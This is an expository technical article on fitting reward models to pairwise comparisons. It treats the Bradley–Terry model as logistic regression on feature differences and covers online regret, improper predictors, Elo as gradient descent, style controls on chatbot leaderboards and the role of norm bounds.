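# Pairwise comparisons as logistic regression on feature differences, and whether improper predictors still define a reward function

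## Comparisons, scalar rewards and sequential prediction

A reward model is a function that takes an item, such as a language model's response to a given prompt, and returns a number meant to track how much people would like it. Developers mostly fit reward models to pairwise comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two items. This is a form of logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. When the comparisons arrive one after another, it becomes online logistic regression, which learning theorists have studied for two decades. Some of the methods with the strongest theoretical guarantees predict comparisons well without producing a single set of scores, so it is unclear whether their predictions define a reward function.

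### What the single number is for

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect more reward. In a video game, the reward can simply be the score, but most tasks people want machines to do have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. A person could watch and grade every attempt, but these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and grading all of it would be far too expensive. Christiano and colleagues instead fitted a reward function to a small number of human judgements and used it to grade everything else. Their contractors compared video clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds over each answer. An experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and the judgements covered less than 1% of what the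 system did.

The same method, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became a standard stage in building chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives two uses for the finished reward model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. During training, the score of a complete response is the reward that the reinforcement learning algorithm tries to increase.

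Both uses require one number per item. With 16 candidate responses, best-of-N takes 16 evaluations and selects the response with the largest value. A program that could only predict the winner of a given pair might have to compare up to 120 pairs, and there might still be no response predicted to beat all the others. Training depends even more on having one number per response, because the algorithm needs a quantity to increase, and the probability of beating another response is undefined until that other response is specified.

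### Why people compare instead of score

The argument for asking people for comparisons instead of scores, even when the goal is to learn a score, goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) describes his method of comparative judgment as resting on the assumption that people are more reliable when they compare two things than when they judge one alone. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning their preferences.

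One problem with scores is that raters use the scale differently, so one person's 4 is another's 3. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts, five for each of three categories, judge 150 Chinese paintings both by rating them from 1 to 5 and by choosing between two paintings, with ties allowed. They measured agreement between the experts' rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made many more comparisons than ratings, which could by itself produce steadier rankings, but the advantage remained when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgements. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also reports, from a smaller exercise with eight participants, that comparisons were faster and more consistent between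 raters.

The first figure, 0.795, is good evidence that comparisons lead to rankings on which people agree, but much weaker evidence that each person's comparisons came from a ranking. Zhao and colleagues turned an expert's comparisons into a ranking with Elo, the chess rating procedure, which gives each painting a single score. If an expert preferred one painting to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, the scores would not show the contradiction.

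Comparisons also don't show how good either option is in absolute terms. If a beat b, both could be excellent or both useless. Lambert notes that the winning response in a training set is often incorrect, only better than the alternative shown. To place their scores on the 1–5 scale, Zhao and colleagues had to bring back the ratings on which the experts closely agreed.

### The Bradley–Terry model

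Getting from comparisons to rewards takes a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(a) for the reward of item a, which can be any real number. The model gives the probability that a beats b as

P(a beats b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any real number into a probability. Its value is one half at 0 and close to 1 for large positive numbers. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the probabilities that a beats b and that b beats a add up to 1. The inverse of σ turns a probability p into its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds that a beats b equal the reward gap r(a) − r(b).

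If the reward for a is 2 higher than the reward for the alternative, the odds on a are e² to 1, about 7.4 to 1, and the probability is 0.88. A gap of 4 gives 0.98. Only the gap enters the formula, so rewards of 2 and 0 give the same probability as rewards of 102 and 100. Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread because the data did not determine where the zero should be.

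*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who was interested in chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts.

Now suppose there are three responses a, b and c to the same prompt, with rewards 3, 1 and 0.

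| Pair | Reward gap (log-odds) | Odds on the first | Probability that the first wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 |
| b against c | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 |
| a against c | 3 | 20.1 to 1 | 0.95 |

The gaps in the first two rows add up to the gap in the third because each is a difference between two of the same three numbers. Under the model, the first two probabilities therefore determine the third.

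Most responses appear only once, so in practice a reward model computes each reward from a description of the item instead of storing a separate value for every response. In the common design Lambert describes, a language model reads the prompt and response, and a small linear layer converts its final internal state into one score. The theory treats that internal state as a given feature vector φ(a), a list of d numbers with Euclidean length at most R. The reward is r(a) = w·φ(a), where the weight vector w has length at most B. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) calls this linear model widely used in the RLHF literature. It is a simplification, because developers usually train the underlying network as well, but it makes the link to logistic regression exact, with the difference φ(a) − φ(b) as the input.

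The Bradley–Terry formula is an assumption about judges, and Christiano and colleagues found it useful to modify it. People still make some mistakes when one clip is obviously better, so they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The forecast becomes 0.9σ(r(a) − r(b)) + 0.05, which never exceeds 0.95. For a reward gap of 2, it is 0.84 instead of 0.88. Every forecast still comes from a single reward function, but the log-odds of the forecasts no longer equal the reward gaps.

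### Forecasting one comparison at a time

The online version of the problem runs in rounds. Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids*, set it out for logistic regression in general, and for comparisons each round goes like this:

1. A pair of items arrives.
2. The learner, meaning the algorithm, states a probability that the first item will win.
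3. The judge picks a winner.
4. The learner pays the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

If the learner assigns a probability of about 0.88 to a winning, its loss is 0.13 if a wins and 2.13 if b wins. A forecast of one half gives a loss of 0.69 for either outcome, and a forecast of 0.999 gives a loss of 6.9 if it is wrong. The loss has no upper bound and is infinite when a forecast made with certainty is wrong. A learner minimizes its expected loss by forecasting the probability it actually holds. For a learner that forecasts with the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss on a round is −ln σ(reward of the winner − reward of the loser), which is the standard training loss for reward models in Lambert's account. Fitting a reward model to a fixed dataset means choosing the rewards that minimize the total loss. In the online setting, the learner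 has to forecast before the data are complete.

A total loss means little by itself. If the judge tosses a coin, every forecaster ends up paying about 0.69 a round or more, and that is no fault of the algorithm. The theory therefore measures regret, which *Logistic Regression Regret* (2020) defines as the extra loss of an algorithm over that of a comparator that uses the same parameters in every round. The comparator here is the best single weight vector, picked with all the outcomes in view:

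Regret = (learner's total log loss) − (smallest total log loss of any one w with length at most B).

Suppose a meets b ten times and wins nine. The best fixed reward gap is ln 9, about 2.2, which gives a forecast of 0.9 every time and a total loss of 3.25 (B must be large enough to allow that gap). A learner that always predicts one half has a total loss of 6.93, so its regret is 3.68. A better learner uses Laplace's rule, which predicts (k + 1)/(m + 2) after k wins for a in m comparisons. Its total loss is 4.70, whichever round b wins, so its regret is 1.45. After 100 comparisons with 90 wins for a, the first learner's regret has grown tenfold, to 36.8, while that of Laplace's rule has reached only 2.6. Theorists look for such slow growth because it means the regret per round approaches zero.

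The arithmetic so far assumes nothing about how the pairs or outcomes were generated, and the regret guarantees assume almost nothing. *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression* (2020) makes "No stochastic assumption (except boundedness)" about the data, and *Logistic Regression* (2014) describes the setting as a game against an adversary who picks the examples. This approach is unusual for statisticians. Most of the theory that Fang and colleagues survey assumes that the outcomes are independent given the pairs, and that the choice of pairs is unrelated to the items' strengths.

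That second assumption is hard to defend in RLHF. In the loop that Christiano and colleagues built, the current reward function trains the system, the system's new behaviour supplies the next clips, and the algorithm sends people the pairs on which several versions of the reward model disagree most. The reward model's earlier predictions therefore affect which comparisons it sees later. Lambert reports that developers also prefer comparisons between responses from the current family of models, and he adds that a judge's preferences may shift while labelling many examples. A guarantee that holds for every sequence covers all of these cases.

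Low regret means only that the learner forecast about as well as the best linear reward would have, which is a low standard if no linear reward fits the judge.

### Good forecasts without a reward

The regret depends only on the probabilities the learner states. A learner can get these by keeping one weight vector, computing two rewards and applying the sigmoid to their difference, but it does not need rewards to take part in the rounds above. An improper predictor is a learner whose forecasts depend on the pair in ways that no single allowed weight vector can reproduce.

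This freedom can greatly reduce the loss. Suppose a judge always prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and sees the three pairs equally often. For any reward function, the three gaps (the preferred item's reward minus the other's) add up to zero. The log loss is a convex function of the gap, so its average over the three pairs is at least its value at a gap of zero, which is 0.69. No reward function can therefore predict better than a fair coin. A table with three entries, each assigning probability 0.88 to the item the judge prefers, has a loss of 0.13 per round. Fang and colleagues similarly use rock-paper-scissors to show that no list of scores can reproduce the probabilities when preferences are cyclic.

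Few real judges are that perverse, though Lambert warns that measured preferences may fail to be transitive as the setting grows more complicated. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, argue that comparison data encode only a probability for each pair, so the existence of a score behind the probabilities is a further assumption, which may be false. Even when a judge's choices all come from the rewards 3, 1 and 0 for a, b and c, a learner that hedges between several weight vectors could predict 0.88 for a against b, 0.73 for b against c, and 0.90 for a against c, where the rewards imply 0.95. Each forecast is sensible, but no three rewards produce them all through the sigmoid. The forecasts still rank a first, b second and c third, which would be enough for picking the best response. Training on a reward requires more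 than an order, and it is an open question at this point how much more or less than an order a given improper predictor will supply.

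## Encoding a comparison as a logistic regression example

Ordinary logistic regression takes a list of numbers x and predicts a yes-or-no label, with probability σ(w·x) of a yes. For example, a hospital might use it to predict readmission from a patient's age and blood pressure. A comparison has two lists of numbers, one for each item, and its outcome is which item was chosen. If the reward is linear, subtracting one list from the other turns the comparison into an ordinary logistic regression example.

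### From two items to one input

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that a beats b are

r(a) − r(b) = w·φ(a) − w·φ(b) = w·(φ(a) − φ(b)).

Write x for the difference vector φ(a) − φ(b), and let the label y be +1 if a wins and −1 if b wins. The probability of the outcome is then σ(y w·x), and the log loss is

ℓ(w) = −ln σ(y w·x) = ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)).

This is the logistic loss, the function that standard logistic regression software minimizes.

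Suppose two features describe an answer to a maths problem: the number of correct steps and the number of irrelevant remarks. Answer a has features (3, 1), answer b has (1, 2), and the weights are (1, −0.5), so the rewards are 2.5 and 0. The difference vector is (2, −1), and its dot product with the weights is 2.5, the same as the reward gap. The predicted probability that a wins is 0.92. The loss is 0.08 if a wins and 2.58 if b wins.

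The loss is convex in w, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. It is convex because ln(1 + e^(−z)) is convex in z, and z = y w·x is linear in w. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, so an algorithm that reduces the loss at each step can find the best weights. The norm bound B guarantees that best weights exist.

The encoding is much older than language models. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) traces it to a 1973 paper by Springall, who assumed that an item's score was a linear combination of measured characteristics. This assumption let sports analysts rate a team from its line-up or funding before it had played a match.

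The sigmoid can also come from an assumption about why judges disagree. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) supposes that every response has a fixed reward, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the annotator always picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, a randomly chosen annotator picks response a over response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)). In the difference encoding, the label is then the sign of w·x + ε, where ε is logistic noise, which is a textbook definition of logistic regression. If the difference between the biases is normally distributed, the result is Thurstone's model.

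### Swapping the items

The Bradley–Terry model does not determine which item to call a. Swapping the two items turns x into −x and y into −y, so the product yx and the loss stay the same for any weights. An analyst can therefore always list the winner first and omit the labels. The loss is then ln(1 + e^(−w·x)), where x is the winner's features minus the loser's.

This symmetry rules out the intercept that most logistic regression software adds. The intercept is a constant c that does not depend on the features, and it makes the prediction σ(w·x + c). In the hospital example, c is the log-odds of readmission for a patient whose features are all zero. In a comparison, x is zero when the two items have identical features, and the probability should then be one half. More generally, the forecasts for a against b and for b against a should add up to 1. With an intercept they are σ(w·x + c) and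 σ(−w·x + c), which add up to 1 only if c is zero.

Accidentally leaving in the intercept c can ruin the fit. If the dataset lists every winner first, all the labels are +1, and the software can push the loss towards zero by raising c alone, without learning anything about the items.

An intercept makes sense when the order of the items means something. Suppose a always denotes the response on the left of the screen. Then the intercept c measures position bias, the judges' tendency to prefer one side regardless of which response is there. With c = 0.2, the left-hand response wins 55% of the time against an equally good one. A response whose reward is 0.5 higher than its rival's wins 67% of the time on the left and 57% on the right. Home advantage in sport works the same way. Some chess-style rating systems add a home-advantage term by hand, and *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) interprets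 this term as a logistic regression coefficient.

Randomizing the sides prevents position bias from favouring any particular response, but a strong bias still shrinks the estimated reward gaps if the model has no term for it. With c = 2, the better response in the last example wins 92% of the time from the left and 18% from the right. The average is 55%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.21 instead of 0.5.

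Position can also go into the feature vector, as an extra feature equal to 1 for the item on the left and 0 for the item on the right. The difference in this feature is +1 or −1 and changes sign when the items are swapped, and its weight is c. This restores the symmetry, but the reward is now defined for a response in a particular position. To score the response itself, an analyst sets the extra feature to the same value for every item.

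### What the subtraction removes

Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards or the weight of any feature that depends only on the prompt. For example, a feature that records the question's difficulty has the same value for both responses, so its entry in the difference vector is zero. A feature that depends on both the prompt and the response can have a nonzero difference. One example is a feature that equals the response's length if the prompt asks for a short answer and 0 otherwise.

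Adding any function g(prompt) to the reward r(prompt, response) leaves the probability of every same-prompt comparison unchanged, so these comparisons determine the rewards only up to a separate additive constant for each prompt.

The term g(prompt) doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, because all the candidates answer the same prompt. It also doesn't change which behaviour is best in reinforcement learning, since the language model receives g(prompt) whatever it writes. It does matter if a developer discards every response with a reward below 2, for example, or concludes that the model is better at poetry than at algebra because its poems have higher rewards. Same-prompt comparisons can't support either use, because they provide no evidence about g(prompt).

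Comparisons across prompts would provide evidence about the shift between prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton point out that the regression does not require the two responses to share a prompt, and Sun and colleagues found no inherent advantage in the usual practice of comparing only responses that do. If a judge compares a poem written for one prompt with a proof written for another, the difference vector keeps the features of both prompts. With enough comparisons of this kind, only one constant for the whole dataset remains undetermined. Fang and colleagues describe the need for such comparisons using a graph whose points are items and whose lines are comparisons. A global ranking is possible only if the graph is connected, and it is not connected when every comparison stays within a single prompt.

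Software usually removes the last free constant by convention. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, require the scores to sum to zero. Fixing one item's score at zero would work equally well.

### One score per item

The original Bradley–Terry model, which has a separate score for each item and no features, fits the same encoding. With N items, let the feature vector of item i be the one-hot vector with a 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. The weight vector w is then the list of scores, and the difference vector for a comparison has +1 for a, −1 for b and zeros elsewhere. With three items, comparing the first against the third gives (1, 0, −1).

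One-hot encoding suits competitors that appear in many comparisons, such as chess players, sports teams and whole language models. Sun and colleagues cite a dataset with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, in which each model took part in over 26,000. In reward modelling, N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N. Without shared features, each pair's scores would be fitted separately from all the others, the winner's score would grow without limit, and a new response would have no score.

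### Elo as a gradient step

The Elo system is a way of fitting the one-hot model one game at a time. To see this, take the derivative of the loss. If p is the probability the model gave to the actual winner, and x is the winner's features minus the loser's, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is −(1 − p)x. Gradient descent moves a small distance against the gradient:

new w = old w + η(1 − p)x,

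where η is the step size. With one-hot features, x has only two non-zero entries, so the winner's score rises by η(1 − p), the loser's falls by the same amount, and everyone else's stays put. An expected win changes little because p is already close to 1. An upset changes a lot.

Elo's rule has the same form in different units. It forecasts a win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−g/400)), where g is the player's rating minus the opponent's, then moves K(1 − p) points from the loser to the winner, where p is the forecast probability that the winner would win. Since 10^(g/400) equals e^(g ln 10/400), an Elo rating is the Bradley–Terry score multiplied by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, plus a constant. So K = (400/ln 10) × η, where η is the step size, and the common choice K = 32 corresponds to η of about 0.184.

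Here are three comparisons, with K = 32 and everyone starting at 1500.

| Result | Forecast for the winner | Points moved | Rating of a | Rating of b | Rating of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 0.500 | 16.0 | 1516.0 | 1484.0 | 1500.0 |
| b beats c | 0.477 | 16.7 | 1516.0 | 1500.7 | 1483.3 |
| c beats a | 0.453 | 17.5 | 1498.5 | 1500.7 | 1500.8 |

Before the second game, b is 16 points below c, or −0.092 in Bradley–Terry units. The forecast probability that b wins is σ(−0.092) = 0.477, so b gains 32 × (1 − 0.477) = 16.7 points by winning.

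The results form a cycle in which everyone wins once and loses once, so a logistic regression fitted to all three games at once gives a, b and c equal scores. Elo rates c slightly highest and a lowest because c beat a in the last game. The Elo forecasts have a total log loss of 2.23, while equal scores would have given 2.08, so the regret is 0.15.

Because Elo is gradient descent on a convex loss, the general theory of online learning applies to it. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, use this to explain why Elo can predict well even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong or the players' skills change. They guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of games, provided the step size shrinks as games accumulate or is chosen in advance to suit the number of games. A K that stays the same however many games are played doesn't meet this condition. The international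 chess federation does lower K, from 40 for newcomers to 20 after 30 games and to 10 for players who reach a rating of 2400. But when two players have different values of K, one doesn't gain as many points as the other loses, so the update is not exactly a gradient step with a single step size.

*Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) shows that Elo with a fixed K gives unbiased forecasts of win rates for players who appear often enough, even if an adversary picks the games, as long as the ratings stay bounded or grow slowly. Each game changes a player's rating by K times the difference between the result and the forecast, so the total change is K times the difference between actual and forecast wins. If a player gains 200 points over 1,000 games with K = 32, the forecasts were too low by 200/32, or about six wins, which is 0.6 percentage points per game. The guarantee covers only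 the average over a player's opponents, so the forecasts could still be much too high against one rival and much too low against another.

Gradient steps are just as easy with shared features, but they also change the rewards of items outside the comparison. After a beats b, the reward of a third item c changes by η(1 − p) φ(c)·x. If c has features in common with the winner, its reward goes up even if nobody has compared it with anything.

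### Every logistic regression problem is a comparison problem

The encoding shows that comparisons are a case of logistic regression. Conversely, if we can choose features freely, any logistic regression example is also a comparison. An example with input x compares two invented items with feature vectors x/2 and −x/2, whose difference is x. If x has length at most 2R, both feature vectors have length at most R and satisfy the original bound.

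A learner designed for comparisons could therefore handle any logistic regression problem. When an input x arrives, an intermediary creates the two items, shows them to the learner, and passes on its forecast that the first item will win. When the label arrives, the intermediary reports the winner. On every round, the learner has the same loss in both problems, and so does every fixed weight vector, so the regret is also the same. Any proof that online logistic regression is hard therefore applies to comparisons too, and having data in pairs does not by itself allow better guarantees.

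The argument requires new items with arbitrary features in every round. Developers can't obtain responses with arbitrary features on demand, so the hardest sequences may never occur in practice, but a guarantee for every sequence must still cover them.

The argument fails in the restricted case of one-hot features. Three items give only three possible difference vectors, apart from their signs, and no pair produces an input such as (0.3, 0.4, −0.1), so a hardness proof that depends on carefully chosen inputs may not apply. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, describes an intermediate case. An AI agent may consist of a language model, a set of tools and a software framework, each with its own score. The input then has +1 for every component of one agent and −1 for every component of the other, and one regression ranks the models,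 tools and frameworks together.

The invented items also explain why the general theory of logistic regression has few implications for rankings. Each item appears in only one comparison, so there are no three items a, b and c whose forecasts could contradict each other. When items recur, the difference vector for a against c is the sum of those for a against b and b against c. An ordinary logistic regression learner treats these three vectors as separate inputs, so its forecasts can contradict each other unless it uses a single weight vector.

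### The language-model leaderboards

The best-known public rankings of language models use this regression. On the website described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a user asks a question, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. *Does style matter?* (2024), published by LMSYS, which then ran the site, describes the calculation. Each vote becomes an input with +1 for the model on the left and −1 for the one on the right, and the label records whether the left-hand model won. A logistic regression on all the votes yields one score per model. LMSYS formerly called these Elo scores, but they don't depend on the order of the votes because all the votes are fitted together. The site also adds 1000 to each score to make the scores look like chess ratings, which doesn't change the predictions because they depend only on differences between scores.

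In August 2024, LMSYS added features for style because it suspected that voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers. For answers of length A and B, the length feature is a normalized version of (A − B)/(A + B). Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) give a ratio of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. Similar features count headings, lists and bold text. Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. Controlling for style moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

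LMSYS warns that these results are observational. An answer that shows its reasoning may be both longer and better, in which case controlling for length also removes some of the measured difference in real quality.

The length ratio changes sign when the answers are swapped, so it satisfies the swap symmetry, but it is not a difference between the two answers' values of a single feature. For answers of 20, 40 and 80 tokens, the ratio is 0.33 for 40 against 20 and again for 80 against 40. If it were a difference of item features, the ratio for 80 against 20 would be the sum, 0.67, but it is 0.60. The forecasts for individual votes therefore do not come from any reward function on answers. Using the difference between the logarithms of the lengths would avoid this, and that difference is nearly proportional to the length ratio when the answers are similar in length.

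The leaderboard still has one score per model, because LMSYS ranks models by their coefficients and leaves out the style terms. The ranking predicts which model would win if both answers had the same style.

The site, now called Arena, has since used the same technique to control for position bias. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models. According to the May 2026 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these contests favoured both the model on the left and models from the same organization as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a feature for each bias to the regression. The position feature marks whether a vote came from such a contest, so it acts as an intercept for those votes only. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that controls for loading time as well as length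 and formatting.

### When a neural network computes the features

So far the features have been fixed and only w has changed. When developers train the underlying network too, the reward is r(a) = f(a; θ), where θ is the network's trainable parameters. The loss depends on the two rewards as before. Swapping the items still changes nothing, and a constant added to both rewards for a prompt still cancels, because both properties follow from subtracting one reward from the other.

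The loss is no longer convex in θ because the rewards are not linear in θ, although it is still convex in the two rewards. A network with two parameters, u and v, shows this. Let the reward be u × v × (a single feature), and let the winner's feature be 1 higher than the loser's. The loss is then ln(1 + e^(−uv)). It is 0.02 when u and v are both 2 and when both are −2. At the midpoint, where both are 0, it is 0.69, so the graph rises above the straight line that joins the two points.

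The regret theorems for gradient descent no longer apply because the loss is no longer convex. Their proofs use the fact that a convex loss never falls below its tangent at the current weights, so the slope limits how much better any other weights could be. If the slope of a convex loss is zero, no improvement is possible. Here the slope is zero at u = v = 0 even though other weights could lower the loss by 0.67 per comparison, and gradient descent starting at that point would never move.

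The existing theory for networks covers fitting a whole dataset and does not bound regret on an arbitrary sequence. Sun and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, that compute rewards from fixed descriptions of the responses. They prove that the error in the predicted probabilities shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, provided that the true reward is smooth enough and that training ends close to the lowest achievable loss. Convexity would have guaranteed this last condition.

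Sun and colleagues also show that a small error in a predicted probability near p becomes an error 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the reward gap. This factor is 4 when the two responses are equally likely to win and 21 when one wins 95% of the time, which is why they recommend comparing responses of similar quality.

A developer who wants the regret guarantees can train only the network's final linear layer and freeze the rest. The features are then fixed again and the loss is convex in w, so the theorems apply, but they bound regret only relative to the best reward that is linear in those features.

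## How the norm bound limits the reward gap

The regret guarantees for linear rewards compare the learner with weight vectors of length at most B. B and the length of the feature vectors together limit how far apart two rewards can be, and so how confident a forecast can become. The limit on the reward gap appears as an exponent in many of the regret bounds.

### From two lengths to one gap

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute value of the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. Since w has length at most B and φ(a) has length at most R, the reward w·φ(a) lies between −BR and BR. The maximal gap M, the largest difference between two rewards that the model class allows, is therefore at most 2BR, and every forecast lies between σ(−2BR) and σ(2BR).

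With B = 5 and R = 1, rewards range from −5 to 5, so the gap between two items is at most 10. Each item's predicted probability of winning is therefore at least σ(−10), about 1 in 22,000. The log loss on any round is at most ln(1 + e^10), just over 10.

A gap of exactly 2BR requires two feature vectors of length R that point in opposite directions. If the features can't be negative, as with counts, the angle between two feature vectors is at most 90 degrees. The difference vector then has length at most R√2 instead of 2R, and the maximal gap in the example drops from 10 to 7.1.

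Many theorems about logistic regression assume inputs of length at most 1, while a difference vector can have length 2R. We can still apply such a theorem if we divide every input by 2R and multiply every weight vector by 2R. The products w·x stay the same, but the weight vectors now have length up to 2BR, so 2BR replaces B in the theorem. For example, *Logistic Regression* has a constant e^(−D) for inputs of length at most 1 and weights of length at most D. If rewards lie in [−5, 5], D is 10 and the factor 1/e^(−D) is about 22,000. Setting D to 5, the bound on a single reward, would incorrectly give 148.

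### Why the gap enters as an exponent

Let z be the log-odds that a forecast gave to the item that won. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)). Its first derivative is −1/(1 + e^z), and its second derivative is e^z/(1 + e^z)². The second derivative divided by the square of the first is e^z, which is at least e^(−M) because z is never below −M.

| Log-odds z given to the winner | Probability given to the winner | Loss | Size of slope | Curvature | Curvature ÷ slope² |
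|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 148 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.105 | 7.4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.14 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 5.01 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 0.0067 |
| −10 | 0.000045 | 10.00 | 1.000 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

The bottom rows show that the loss is almost a straight line when a forecast is confident and wrong. Raising z from −10 to −9 lowers the loss by 0.9999, and raising it from −9 to −8 lowers it by 0.9998. The loss curves more near z = 0, where going from 0 to 1 lowers it by 0.38 and going from 1 to 2 lowers it by only 0.19. On the straight part, the slope gives the direction to move the weights but almost no information about how far to move them.

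The same identity holds for the weight vector. In any direction, the curvature of a round's loss is e^z times the square of its slope. Second-order algorithms such as the Online Newton Step rely on this relation. They assign each past round a curvature of α times its squared slope and use the accumulated curvature to decide how far to move. For the proof to hold, α must be small enough for every allowed forecast, so it is set to e^(−M), and its inverse, e^M, appears in the regret bound. Theorists call a loss α-exp-concave when its curvature is always at least α times its squared slope, because e^(−α × loss) is then concave. Plain gradient descent does not use curvature and avoids the factor e^M, but its regret grows faster with the number of rounds.

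### The maximal gap in Elo points

The forecast odds on the better item equal e raised to the reward gap, so they can be at most e^M.

| Elo gap | Reward gap | Odds on the stronger player | Probability that the weaker player wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.8 to 1 | 36% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 3.2 to 1 | 24% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 9.1% |
| 800 | 4.61 | 100 to 1 | 1.0% |
| 1,737 | 10 | 22,026 to 1 | 0.0045% |

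Each additional 400 points of rating difference multiplies both the odds and the factor in the regret bound by 10. A rating list that spans 800 points has a factor of 100, which is tolerable. Rewards in [−5, 5] correspond to a span of 1,737 points, which gives a factor of about 22,000.

### Choosing the norm when each item has its own score

A Euclidean bound can allow much larger gaps than the analyst intended. Suppose there are N items with one-hot features, so that the weight vector is the list of scores, and the analyst wants to include every list in which no two scores differ by more than G. Adding a constant to all the scores changes no forecast, so it is enough to consider the version of each list that sums to zero, which is also the shortest. If N is even, the longest such list has half the scores at G/2 and the other half at −G/2. Its length is G√N/2, so B must be at least that large.

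A ball of this radius also contains a very different list, with one score at B/√2, another at −B/√2 and all the rest at zero. The gap between those two items is B√2, or G√(N/2). For 100 items and an intended gap of 5, B is 25 and the ball admits gaps of 35. The factor e^M rises from 148 to about 2 × 10^15, although the analyst never believed in a gap above 5. (The general formula 2BR would give 50. It allows for feature vectors that point in opposite directions, whereas one-hot vectors are always at right angles.)

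Shrinking the ball to a radius of 3.54 limits every gap to 5, but it also rules out most of the lists the analyst wanted. For example, if half the items are equally strong and the other half equally weak, the largest possible gap between the halves is 0.71.

Bounding each score directly works much better here. If every score must lie between −G/2 and G/2, the largest possible gap is G for any number of items, and every list of scores with gaps up to G fits after adding the same constant to each score. The allowed set is still convex, and a gradient method can stay inside it by clipping any score that crosses the limit. The constant e^(−M) depends only on the range of the log-odds, so it remains e^(−5) in the example.

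Direct bounds are harder to use with shared features because the analyst would have to restrict w·x for every pair that might appear, and in the online setting nobody knows these pairs in advance. A bound on the length of w covers every pair whose feature vectors have length at most R, including pairs not yet seen.

### Items that never lose

Without a norm bound, a best weight vector may not exist. Suppose a beats b in all ten of their comparisons. The total loss is 0.067 at a reward gap of 5 and 0.00045 at a gap of 10, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. The fitted gap is therefore infinite, and the predicted probability that a beats b is 1.

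With more items, finite scores exist only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. This condition fails if any item has won or lost all its comparisons, and it often fails when data are sparse. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* deals with rankings that change over time, where a single date may have too few results for an ordinary fit. It smooths the comparisons over neighbouring dates before estimating the scores.

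The more common remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. If the penalty is half the squared length of w, the fitted gap after one win out of one is 0.67, which gives a forecast of 0.66. The gap is 2.13 after ten wins out of ten, and 3.91 after 100 out of 100, which gives a forecast of 0.98. A hard limit also keeps the scores finite, but a single win is enough to push the fitted gap to that limit. With a maximal gap of 5, the forecast after one win is 0.993.

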